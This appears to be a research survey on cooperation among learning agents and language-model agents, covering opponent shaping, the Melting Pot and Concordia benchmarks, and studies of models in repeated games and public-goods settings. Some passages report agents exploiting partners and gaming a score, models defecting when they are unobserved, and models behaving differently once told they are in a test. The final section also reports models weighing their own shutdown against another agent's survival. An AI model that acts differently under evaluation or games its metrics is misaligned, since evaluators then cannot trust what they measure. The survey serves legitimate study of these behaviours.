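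| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, where 90 per cent of the naive pairs had settled for hare, every pair with a shaper hunted stag. Both players want that outcome, so the shaper's self-interest was enough to reach it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, self-interest led the shaper to exploit the target almost totally. The target could have guaranteed itself 1 a round by always defecting, but it ended with 0.10. The shaper at first cooperated enough to keep the target cooperating, then gradually withdrew its own cooperation.

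The shaper produced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed its rewards so that this outcome gave it the highest reward. When they rewarded it with the players' total payoff instead, it cooperated while the target defected, much as a selfish partner can exploit a lone prosocial agent. The shaper's extra information did not explain its success, because a naive learner given a summary of past outcomes could not shape its co-player.

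These results matter most for models that keep learning from their interactions after deployment. This kind of shaper cannot change a model with frozen weights between episodes, although Weis and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agent could also exploit adaptation within an episode. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test larger models or let the agents talk, and either change could make shaping easier or harder.

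Other researchers have used shaping to make language models harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning drove models towards greedy behaviour in every social dilemma tested. Models trained with a version of advantage alignment learned to reciprocate and resisted agents trained specifically to exploit them.

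### Who gains from shaping?

Self-interested shaping favours whichever player shapes better. Two equally capable agents often reach an equal outcome in a symmetric game, where neither player has a stronger position or more to lose, but most of the experiments use such games. By the folk theorem, repeated games can have many unequal equilibria, and a shaper has an incentive to steer towards one that favours it.

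The agent that commits first can take the larger share. In Lu and colleagues' game of chicken, M-FOS normally started from a random policy. LOLA committed to going straight after its first update and averaged 0.87 to M-FOS's −0.94. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it committed first and averaged 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5. The agents avoided nearly all crashes in both cases.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from two-player games, where an agent can see whose behaviour it has changed. In a larger group, each co-player learns from many others at once, so any one agent has less influence on it, and everyone shares the benefit of teaching it to cooperate. A self-interested agent may therefore leave the shaping to others, as it may with punishment.

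## How well do trained agents generalise to new partners in mixed-motive games?

When interests partly conflict, an unfamiliar co-player may be a defector, a generous cooperator or something in between, and each calls for a different response. Most of the experiments on social dilemmas tested agents with the co-players they had trained with, while cross-play experiments in Hanabi and Overcooked paired agents with unfamiliar partners that shared their goal. Melting Pot, a collection of games that DeepMind released in 2021 for testing agents, includes social dilemmas with unfamiliar co-players.

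### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a company that makes driverless cars and does not know whether they will be a small minority on the road or soon the majority. The cars must therefore cope with drivers they have never met and also do well if every car behaves as they do.

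In Melting Pot, a *substrate* is the physical part of a game, including its map, objects and rules. A *background population* is a set of agents that the designers have already trained. A *test scenario* combines the two. Researchers may train their own "focal" agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but never with the background agents. The test is zero-shot, so the focal agents can adapt to the background agents only within an episode.

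Scenarios come in three main modes:

- In *resident* mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. This usually tests whether a group's cooperation survives the arrival of a few newcomers.
- In *visitor* mode, background agents outnumber focal agents. This often tests whether an agent can pick up the customs of an unfamiliar group.
- In *universalisation* mode, there are no background agents. The test draws one policy from the focal population and gives every player a copy of it.

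The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, the average return of the focal agents. With N players, of whom m are focal, it is

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

where E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected return and cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background agent. What the background agents earn does not count. Outside universalisation mode, the test draws a policy independently for each focal agent, so a group cannot count on having, say, exactly two agents that clean and five that eat.

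A new set of co-players changes the problem without the considerable work of writing a new game for every test. The designers train these co-players, called background agents, by rewarding them for particular events, then use short scripts to combine the trained behaviours. In the game Clean Up, one such agent cleans only if others are cleaning.

This method can test for an ability that no existing agent has. In one version of Harvest, each walled orchard has two entrances, so two agents must each guard one and trust the other not to strip the trees. The designers could not train agents to trust each other in this way, so they penalised background agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. Each background agent then guarded its own side and left the other half alone, which made it a good partner for any agent that could trust it.

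### A scenario worked by hand

Suppose each of eight players plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with every other player in an episode. We can compare three focal populations. One always cooperates and one always defects. Players in the third, the "matchers", see what a partner is about to do and cooperate unless the partner is about to defect.

In a resident scenario with six focal agents and two background defectors, each focal agent meets five others of its kind and both defectors. A cooperator's return is 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 15, a matcher's is 5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 17, and a defector's is 7 × 1 = 7. In a visitor scenario, one focal agent meets seven background agents that always cooperate.

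| Focal per-capita return | Cooperators | Defectors | Matchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training group of eight | 21 | 7 | 21 |
| Resident, with two defectors | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| Visitor, among seven cooperators | 21 | 35 | 21 |
| Universalisation | 21 | 7 | 21 |

The choice of scenarios can change which population wins. When the final score averages the resident and visitor scenarios, the defectors win with 21, ahead of the matchers with 19 and the cooperators with 18. Adding the universalisation test puts the matchers first with 19.7 and the defectors last with 16.3.

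### The first results

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer and stronger one; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. They used each algorithm to train selfish agents and, except in zero-sum games, prosocial agents that shared their rewards. V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and A3C, but its lead came from competitive games. In mixed-motive games the three did about equally well.

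The prosocial agents did worse overall than the selfish ones, even though many of them had done better in training. The table shows A3C's focal per-capita returns in an eight-player video game based on the prisoner's dilemma. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when two players interact, the tokens they hold determine their payoffs.

| Test | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Training group | 7.1 | 20.0 |
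| Universalisation | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| Resident, with two cooperators | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Resident, with two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Visitor, among seven cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Visitor, among seven agents that retaliate after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 |

Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents had trained only with other cooperators, so they had learned to cooperate but not to protect themselves, and defectors could exploit them. The same happened in Harvest. Prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 65.7 with their training group, but 24.5 with two greedy, aggressive background agents and 13.4 with six. Selfish V-MPO agents, which had already learned to strip the orchard, scored about 16 in all three cases. Agents that moved at random scored 30 in the training setting.

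Exploitation cannot be the whole explanation, because the prosocial A3C agent scored only 5.7 even among seven cooperators, which were not trying to exploit it. One possible reason is that an agent with shared rewards has no need to compete for tokens or partners, since it gains just as much when another member of its group gets them. It may then be left with few of either when it is placed among faster strangers. Shared rewards also bring back the problems of credit assignment and lazy agents.

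In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random in training. In one scenario, all three selfish algorithms scored zero, and so did an *exploiter*, a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario. The prosocial V-MPO agents scored 28.4. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and concern for others depending on the situation.

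The universalisation tests, in which every player is a copy of the same agent, also showed that some agents relied on a division of labour within their training group. Prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 188.6 in Clean Up with their training group, but 13.5 with copies of themselves. In a game about running chemical reactions, OPRE's score fell from 237.9 to 1.5. Agents that had learned only one job did badly when no other player did the rest.

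### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also added *roles*, so that players in the same game can have different abilities, observations or tastes. A focal population now supplies policies for each role, without advance information about which roles it will fill in a test.

A version of A3C, renamed ACB, now came first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the ranking changed mainly because all three algorithms now used PopArt, a component that keeps learning stable when rewards vary greatly in size. In the first study, only V-MPO had used it. The researchers did not tune each algorithm carefully, and they warn against treating the ranking as definitive.

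Prosocial agents again did worse on average, but this time they did best in several social dilemmas, including Clean Up, two versions of Harvest, and the games based on the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Agents, scenarios and training set-up had all changed since 2021, so the comparison does not show what caused the improvement. It does suggest that prosocial training need not produce poor results in those games.

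Some high scores were artefacts of the scoring scale. Melting Pot usually rescales returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Coins, the random agent lost so many points that every trained agent scored well by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In some of the cooking games, the random agent beat all the trained ones in a scenario with skilled background cooks, because it stayed out of their way.

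### The 2023 contest

An open contest in 2023 invited other researchers to improve on earlier results. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that it attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Of these teams, 73 submitted agents in the first phase and 23 reached the final. Each team had to supply focal agents for four games.

| Game | Players | Source of conflict |
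|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with tokens | 8 | Defecting pays more than cooperating |
| Clean Up | 7 | Cleaning helps everyone but earns nothing |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen faster if most are one colour, but players prefer different colours |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players can live in peace or invade their neighbours |

The teams developed their agents with 22 public scenarios. Then, for ten days, they could see their scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and revise their agents. In the final, the organisers ran up to three entries from each team on all 51, with 80 episodes per scenario, and ranked teams by average focal return. They rescaled the scores so that anything above 1 beat the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*, and eight of the 23 teams scored above 1.

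The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game rather than learning, and its designers improved the rules by watching where it went wrong. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because the games' rules were fairly easy to understand, and that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated games. Other successful entries used reinforcement learning with extra rewards, value decomposition, or a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning.

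The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how several leading teams worked around the problem of unfamiliar partners by giving their agents a way to recognise one another. In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents began each episode with a fixed routine of turning and firing a harmless beam. If a neighbour did not do the same, they treated it as an outsider and tried to get within range to attack it. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners. These two left to eat if they saw enough other players cleaning.

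Another team, which used reinforcement learning, thought the ideal policy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against all others. It could not find a way to distinguish its own agents from others using only the images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

Such policies could raise the score without cooperating with strangers. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, and that hand-written policies were the worst in this respect. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and shared its territory. The top two teams also ranked highest because of a few games and did very badly in others. The winning team was among the weakest at the prisoner's dilemma, where its agents tended to defect.

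The organisers drew three lessons. First, they had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between focal and background agents, but had not planned for hand-written policies that would. Second, ranking teams separately on each game would have stopped a team from winning by doing well in only a few. Third, using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than using one.

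### Ability profiles

A total score cannot show whether an entry did well by cooperating. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the contest's organisers, tried to find out by comparing scores between scenarios. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 hidden scenarios with the kinds of cooperation it required. The team removed duplicate labels and any associated with higher scores, which left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following, teaching, time pressure, acting as a visitor and being prosocial towards newcomers.

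For each entry, the model estimates an ability θⱼ for each demand j, and a *base chance* ρ that represents how well the entry does when a demand is absent. All of these lie between 0 and 1. If δᵢⱼ is 1 when scenario i makes demand j and 0 when it does not, the expected score is

Λᵢ = Πⱼ [(1 − δᵢⱼ) ρ + δᵢⱼ θⱼ]

The model multiplies the seven factors, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, entry A might have a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6, while entry B has 0.85 and 0.9.

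| Expected score | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| No demands | 0.95⁷ = 0.70 | 0.85⁷ = 0.32 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.95⁶ × 0.6 = 0.44 | 0.85⁶ × 0.9 = 0.34 |

Entry B is better at reciprocity, but A scores higher in both scenarios. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did well where the labelled kinds of cooperation were not needed, but some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities in reciprocity, convention following and treatment of newcomers. Teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly distinguished between entries.

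The winner's hand-written rules are consistent with this account, but several entries that used learning also had high base chances. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

The evidence for the profiles is limited. Some demands occurred in only a few scenarios. Others always occurred together, so the data could not separate partner choice from time pressure, or teaching from sanctioning. The labels predicted scores poorly for several entries, which Tešić and colleagues left out of the profiles. The model also does not account for which game a scenario belongs to, so an entry that was simply good at one game could appear to have whatever abilities that game's scenarios were labelled as requiring.

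A more basic problem is that the model infers an ability from focal returns alone, not from what the agents did. An agent that earned a high return by exploiting reciprocators would therefore get a high reciprocity score. This could easily happen, since the selfish A3C agent in the first study scored 52.3 among agents that retaliate, while the prosocial one scored 8.7.

### What does a high focal return measure?

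Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and co-players, but their formula for it was the average focal return. They tried to close the gap between definition and formula by choosing scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting welfare, but the score did not require it to promote welfare. According to the notes for the original prisoner's dilemma scenarios, a rational visitor among unconditional cooperators should exploit them.

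A high focal return therefore shows that agents earned a lot for themselves and their own group among unfamiliar co-players. This is useful to know because an agent that strangers can easily exploit is unlikely to sustain cooperation for long. Resident and universalisation scenarios also penalise agents that defect against everyone. But a high score doesn't show whether an agent created value with strangers, took it from them or, in the cooking games, just kept out of their way.

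Agapiou and colleagues defend focal return as the main measure because it is clear, allows algorithms to be compared and works in every game. The total return of all players, for example, cannot be used to rank players in a zero-sum game. This is a good reason to use focal return across the whole collection, but a weaker one for the contest, where all four games had mixed motives and total return would have been informative.

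Leibo and colleagues had already proposed two secondary measures in 2021: the background agents' average return, which may indicate how the tested agents would affect people around them, and how equally the background agents share their gains. Background agents usually earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. In a game based on chicken, prosocial agents greatly increased the background agents' returns but made them slightly less equal, probably because not every background agent could find a prosocial partner to exploit.

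Background return can also be misleading. In the worked example, the two background defectors earn 31 each among focal cooperators, but only 7 each among matchers or other defectors. A test that rewarded high background returns would therefore favour agents that let themselves be exploited. A test that rewarded high total returns would do the same, since the total is 152 with cooperators and 116 with matchers. Background return is most useful when the background agents are cooperative. In the visitor scenario, each background cooperator earns 21 beside a cooperator or a matcher and 18 beside a defector, so the measure correctly reflects the harm done by defectors.

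Recent studies report several measures. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports the group's total return, the lowest return of any agent, and Nash welfare, a variant of the geometric mean that rewards both high and equal returns. If two agents earn 9 and 1, the total is 10, the lowest return is 1 and the Nash welfare is about 3.5. If they earn 5 each, the total is the same but the other two measures rise to 5. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also measures how evenly the agents share the work, which would show if one member of a Clean Up group did all the cleaning.

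### Newer benchmarks

Melting Pot is slow to run, which limits how many training methods researchers can compare. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine environments, mostly from Melting Pot 2.0, to run on graphics processors, which made training at least 50 times faster. They used the rebuilt environments to test how far agents need to share rewards. In the table, a ratio of 0.5 means an agent values a co-player's reward half as much as its own.

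| Average return | Own reward only | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Gift Refinement, agents can give away tokens that become more valuable to the receiver. In this game and on the open Harvest map, returns were lower when agents shared rewards less than fully. In Clean Up, agents did best when they kept some interest in their own reward, perhaps because this made credit assignment easier. However, results at the middle sharing ratios varied widely between runs.

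These returns come from agents playing with their training partners, so they do not measure generalisation. A second experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer, mixing agents trained on shared rewards with agents trained on their own rewards and varying the number of each. On the open Harvest map, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns because it took the last apple from each patch. When the apples were in two separate rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do this, because a lone one that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other.

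Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, present 20 environments whose payoffs follow explicit formulas. Researchers can compare a trained agent with policies derived from game theory, which Melting Pot's video games do not provide. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in every environment under three reward schemes. They regard their collection as complementary to Melting Pot, which puts more weight on how whole populations behave. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the successor to the 2023 contest. The new contest still tested agents with strangers but replaced the video games with situations described in words.

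## Do language-model agents cooperate with strangers?

The agents in Melting Pot's video games began by acting at random and learned everything, including how to move, from rewards. A language-model agent begins with what its model learned from human writing and from its developer's later training. This includes human norms, such as splitting a cost equally, and probably descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma. The agent can also adapt to a partner within an episode through in-context learning, and it responds to the wording of a situation as well as to the payoffs.

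Shared norms might help agents that have never met to cooperate, but they also make experiments harder to interpret. An agent may cooperate out of habit, because its training data included the results of a famous experiment, or because of a single word in the prompt.

### Norms, memory and wording

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried to separate these influences in twelve models that anyone can download. Some prompt changes altered only the form of the information, for instance by listing the two actions in the opposite order. These affected behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but in one of them a model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Other changes altered the content, for instance by giving agents a selfish persona or labelling one action fair and the other exploitative. These affected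 behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons.

To test for memorised behaviour, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the ultimatum game. Normally, if the responder rejects the proposed split of 100 points, both players get nothing. In the changed version, a responder that rejects the split gets 40 points, so it should reject any offer below 40. Only the one model trained in step-by-step reasoning set the correct threshold. Two others moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three showed no threshold.

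In a third experiment, on conventions, groups of 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to pick the same name from a list of ten. They seemed to agree without needing to negotiate, but they were apparently helped by the list's shared order, the kind of arbitrary label that other-play teaches agents to ignore. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

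*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number changed how often language models cooperated, even though this leaves the incentives unchanged. The size of the effect depended on the language of the prompt, but the translations also differed in wording, so language itself may not be the cause of that difference.

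### The Concordia contest

The largest test of language-model agents with strangers in mixed-motive settings is the 2024 successor to the Melting Pot contest. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a platform on which agents write what they want to do in ordinary language. A "game master", itself a language model, decides what happens and tells each agent what it observes. The contest used five worlds:

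| World | What the agents do | Why cooperation is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt | Talk does not bind anyone |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends | Friends prefer different pubs, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Negotiate the price of fruit | Each merchant wants a better price, but both lose if they make no deal |
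| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike | A strike raises everyone's pay if enough workers join, but strikers lose wages |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Leaders must also satisfy their own villagers and keep their promises |

Every agent ran on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not gain an advantage by using a stronger model. Teams wrote only the code around the model, which controlled what the agent remembered and how it reasoned before acting. They developed this code on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested it on 14 new ones that varied the time and place, the number of players and the co-players. As in Melting Pot, there were both resident and visitor scenarios.

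In Melting Pot, agents could earn high returns by exploiting strangers. The Concordia organisers tried to prevent this by choosing situations where an agent could do well only by finding outcomes that also benefited others. This only partly worked, because some of the new scenarios had uncooperative co-players and agents could still profit from others' mistakes.

About 197 people took part, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the worst possible score in a scenario and 1 is the best. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario, but agents did fairly badly in most.

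Smith and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to compare the entries with a baseline called the "rational agent". The baseline came 16th out of 26 with 1,477 points, and the top entry had 1,588. Under the usual Elo formula, an agent with that lead comes out ahead about 65 per cent of the time. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between scenarios, only five entries did clearly better than the baseline.

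Before the contest, the organisers labelled each world with the abilities they expected it to require. Agents scored between 10 and 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring entries were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is how groups enforce their norms.

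The ranking also changed when the co-players changed. In a final round, the five best entries and the baseline played one another. The entry that had ranked fourth came first in the Elo ratings, and the previous leader came last, below the baseline. Under three other ranking methods, the same entry came first, but the previous leader came fourth and the baseline last.

Smith and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Many teams had scored much higher on the public scenarios, so the low scores may reflect agents fitted to those scenarios rather than a limit on what language models can do. Gemma 2 sometimes produced no meaningful output, and agents lost track of their goals or departed from the strategy in their own code. All 14 scenarios used only text. Because every agent ran on one small model from 2024, the contest mostly measured how much surrounding code could improve that model's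 performance, and its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Repeated games

Researchers have run many more tests with simple repeated games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but never cooperated again after its partner defected once. It also did badly when two players wanted to meet but preferred different places. Even when its partner alternated between the two places, which offered a fair solution, GPT-4 did not learn to alternate with it. Asking the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own improved its play.

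*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this. The models performed similarly in competitive games and in games where they only had to coordinate, but very differently in games like the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows three contrasting models.

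| How often the model cooperated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| After the opponent cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the opponent defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| In the last round | 56.9% | 0.0% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine, then always defected in round ten, the last, when nobody could punish it. This suggests that it had been cooperating to protect its reputation. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not reason backwards from the end of the game. A tit-for-tat player would also cooperate in round ten with any opponent that had cooperated in round nine.

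An overall cooperation rate depends heavily on the opponents. Based on the response rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 71 per cent of the time with opponents that cooperate in three quarters of rounds, but only 27 per cent of the time with opponents that cooperate in one quarter. The nine frontier models in the study played only scripted opponents, with one game per pairing, while the 16 smaller models also played one another, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from their different opponents. The numbers of games stated for the two parts of the study also do not add up to its stated total.

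de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, controlled the opponents more closely. Their models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner that was either generous or extortionate, in the sense Press and Dyson described. The prompt gave the partner a good, bad or unknown reputation, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o responded to all three signals. Together with a human comparison group, they cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners of good reputation and 33.4 per cent with partners of bad reputation.

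Newer models that reason before answering (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) based their choices mostly on the partner's strategy and reputation. They also cooperated almost every time in a "harmony game", where cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated less consistently in that game, which suggests that some of their choices came from imitating familiar patterns rather than from the payoffs.

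### Shared fisheries and public funds

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, tested a larger group, with five language-model agents sharing a resource such as a fishery. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, the lake refills completely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, too few for everyone to take 12 again.

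Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best one preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, and also when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did (*universalisation*). These results are for models from 2024, but the set-up has influenced later work.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied contributions to a shared fund. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members, so in a fund of seven a contributor got back about 0.23 of each token. Agents could choose to join a version of the fund that let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Including the extra tokens provided for rewards and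 punishments, each agent earned 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

| Model | Trained to reason step by step | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 |
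| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several economic games, and finds that reasoning models also punished defectors less. Groups that included reasoning models earned less in total.

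More reasoning may not always reduce cooperation. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6, although results at the highest setting varied widely. Its payoff fell, probably because it punished more. Each punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, so the group lost 4. The comparison between reasoning models and other models also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because all the reasoning models in the table came from OpenAI, while the others came from three developers.

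### Contributing out of habit

An agent that always contributes its share will look cooperative in most of these games, even if it doesn't understand what its contribution achieves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which contributing is sometimes pointless. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. They keep what they have left if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, they lose all of it with probability p.

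A player who pays an equal share of the target gives up 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group only if p is above one half. At p = 0.1, paying leaves each player with 20 instead of an average of 36. The table shows the results for six copies of each model playing together at eleven levels of risk.

| Model | Units paid when the risk was zero | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
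|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Four of the five models paid even when the risk of disaster was zero and paying helped nobody. Strong risk aversion could explain paying 20 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but not paying when there is no danger. The exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk and its usual share at every other level. Grok 4.20 kept paying after the pool had reached its target. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always fell just short of the target.

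The original prompt did not give the players a goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 at 10 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Three of the models, including Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, could usually work out which choice earned more on average when the experimenters asked them separately, but did not play that way.

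These habits could cause mixed groups to fail. Six Gemini players always reached the target, but five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Five payments of 20 and one of 18 add up to 118, 2 units short of the target. But Grok's overpayments often rescued groups that would otherwise have failed.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated populations in which agents tended to copy whichever model earned more. Within a game, the player who pays least earns most. In a population of six agents, this advantage favoured Qwen, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini did best when the risk was moderate or high, because its groups kept their savings more often.

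### Do more capable models cooperate more?

More capable models coordinate better when they try to. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared how well eleven models solved tasks alone and together. The weakest lost about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate, and the strongest lost less. This fits Chirra and colleagues' finding that newer models wrote programs that worked well with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked.

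Willingness to give something up for others shows no such trend. In Affonso's study, cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Which company developed a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, its generation or whether it could reason. A company that replaces a model with its successor may therefore get an agent that treats partners differently.

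Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, asked why newer models cooperate. In their simulation, an agent must earn credits to pay for its own computing, and it shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of tasks that determine what it and another agent earn. They varied what they told the agent about the other agent and whether future partners would see its choice. If an agent is more generous when future partners will see its choice, it is at least partly protecting its reputation.

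Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for almost any other agent as highly as its own. It usually accepted its own shutdown to keep the other agent running, but it was more willing to let the other agent shut down if that agent spent spare credits on video games. Making its choices public had little effect. Perrault and Wilder conclude that calculated self-interest was not its main motive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was more selective. It valued another agent's credits as much as its own if the prompt described that agent as its "continuation" or its "fork", or as having similar goals, and less otherwise. It often accepted its own shutdown so that a "continuation" could earn 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. It became more generous when its choices were public. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, behaved much the same way.

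Another version of the prompt told the agents that they were in a test that would be run many times and scored on the average credits earned. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then became much more selfish, while Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself over other agents. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models do not have firm dispositions in this area, so the results may not predict behaviour in other settings.

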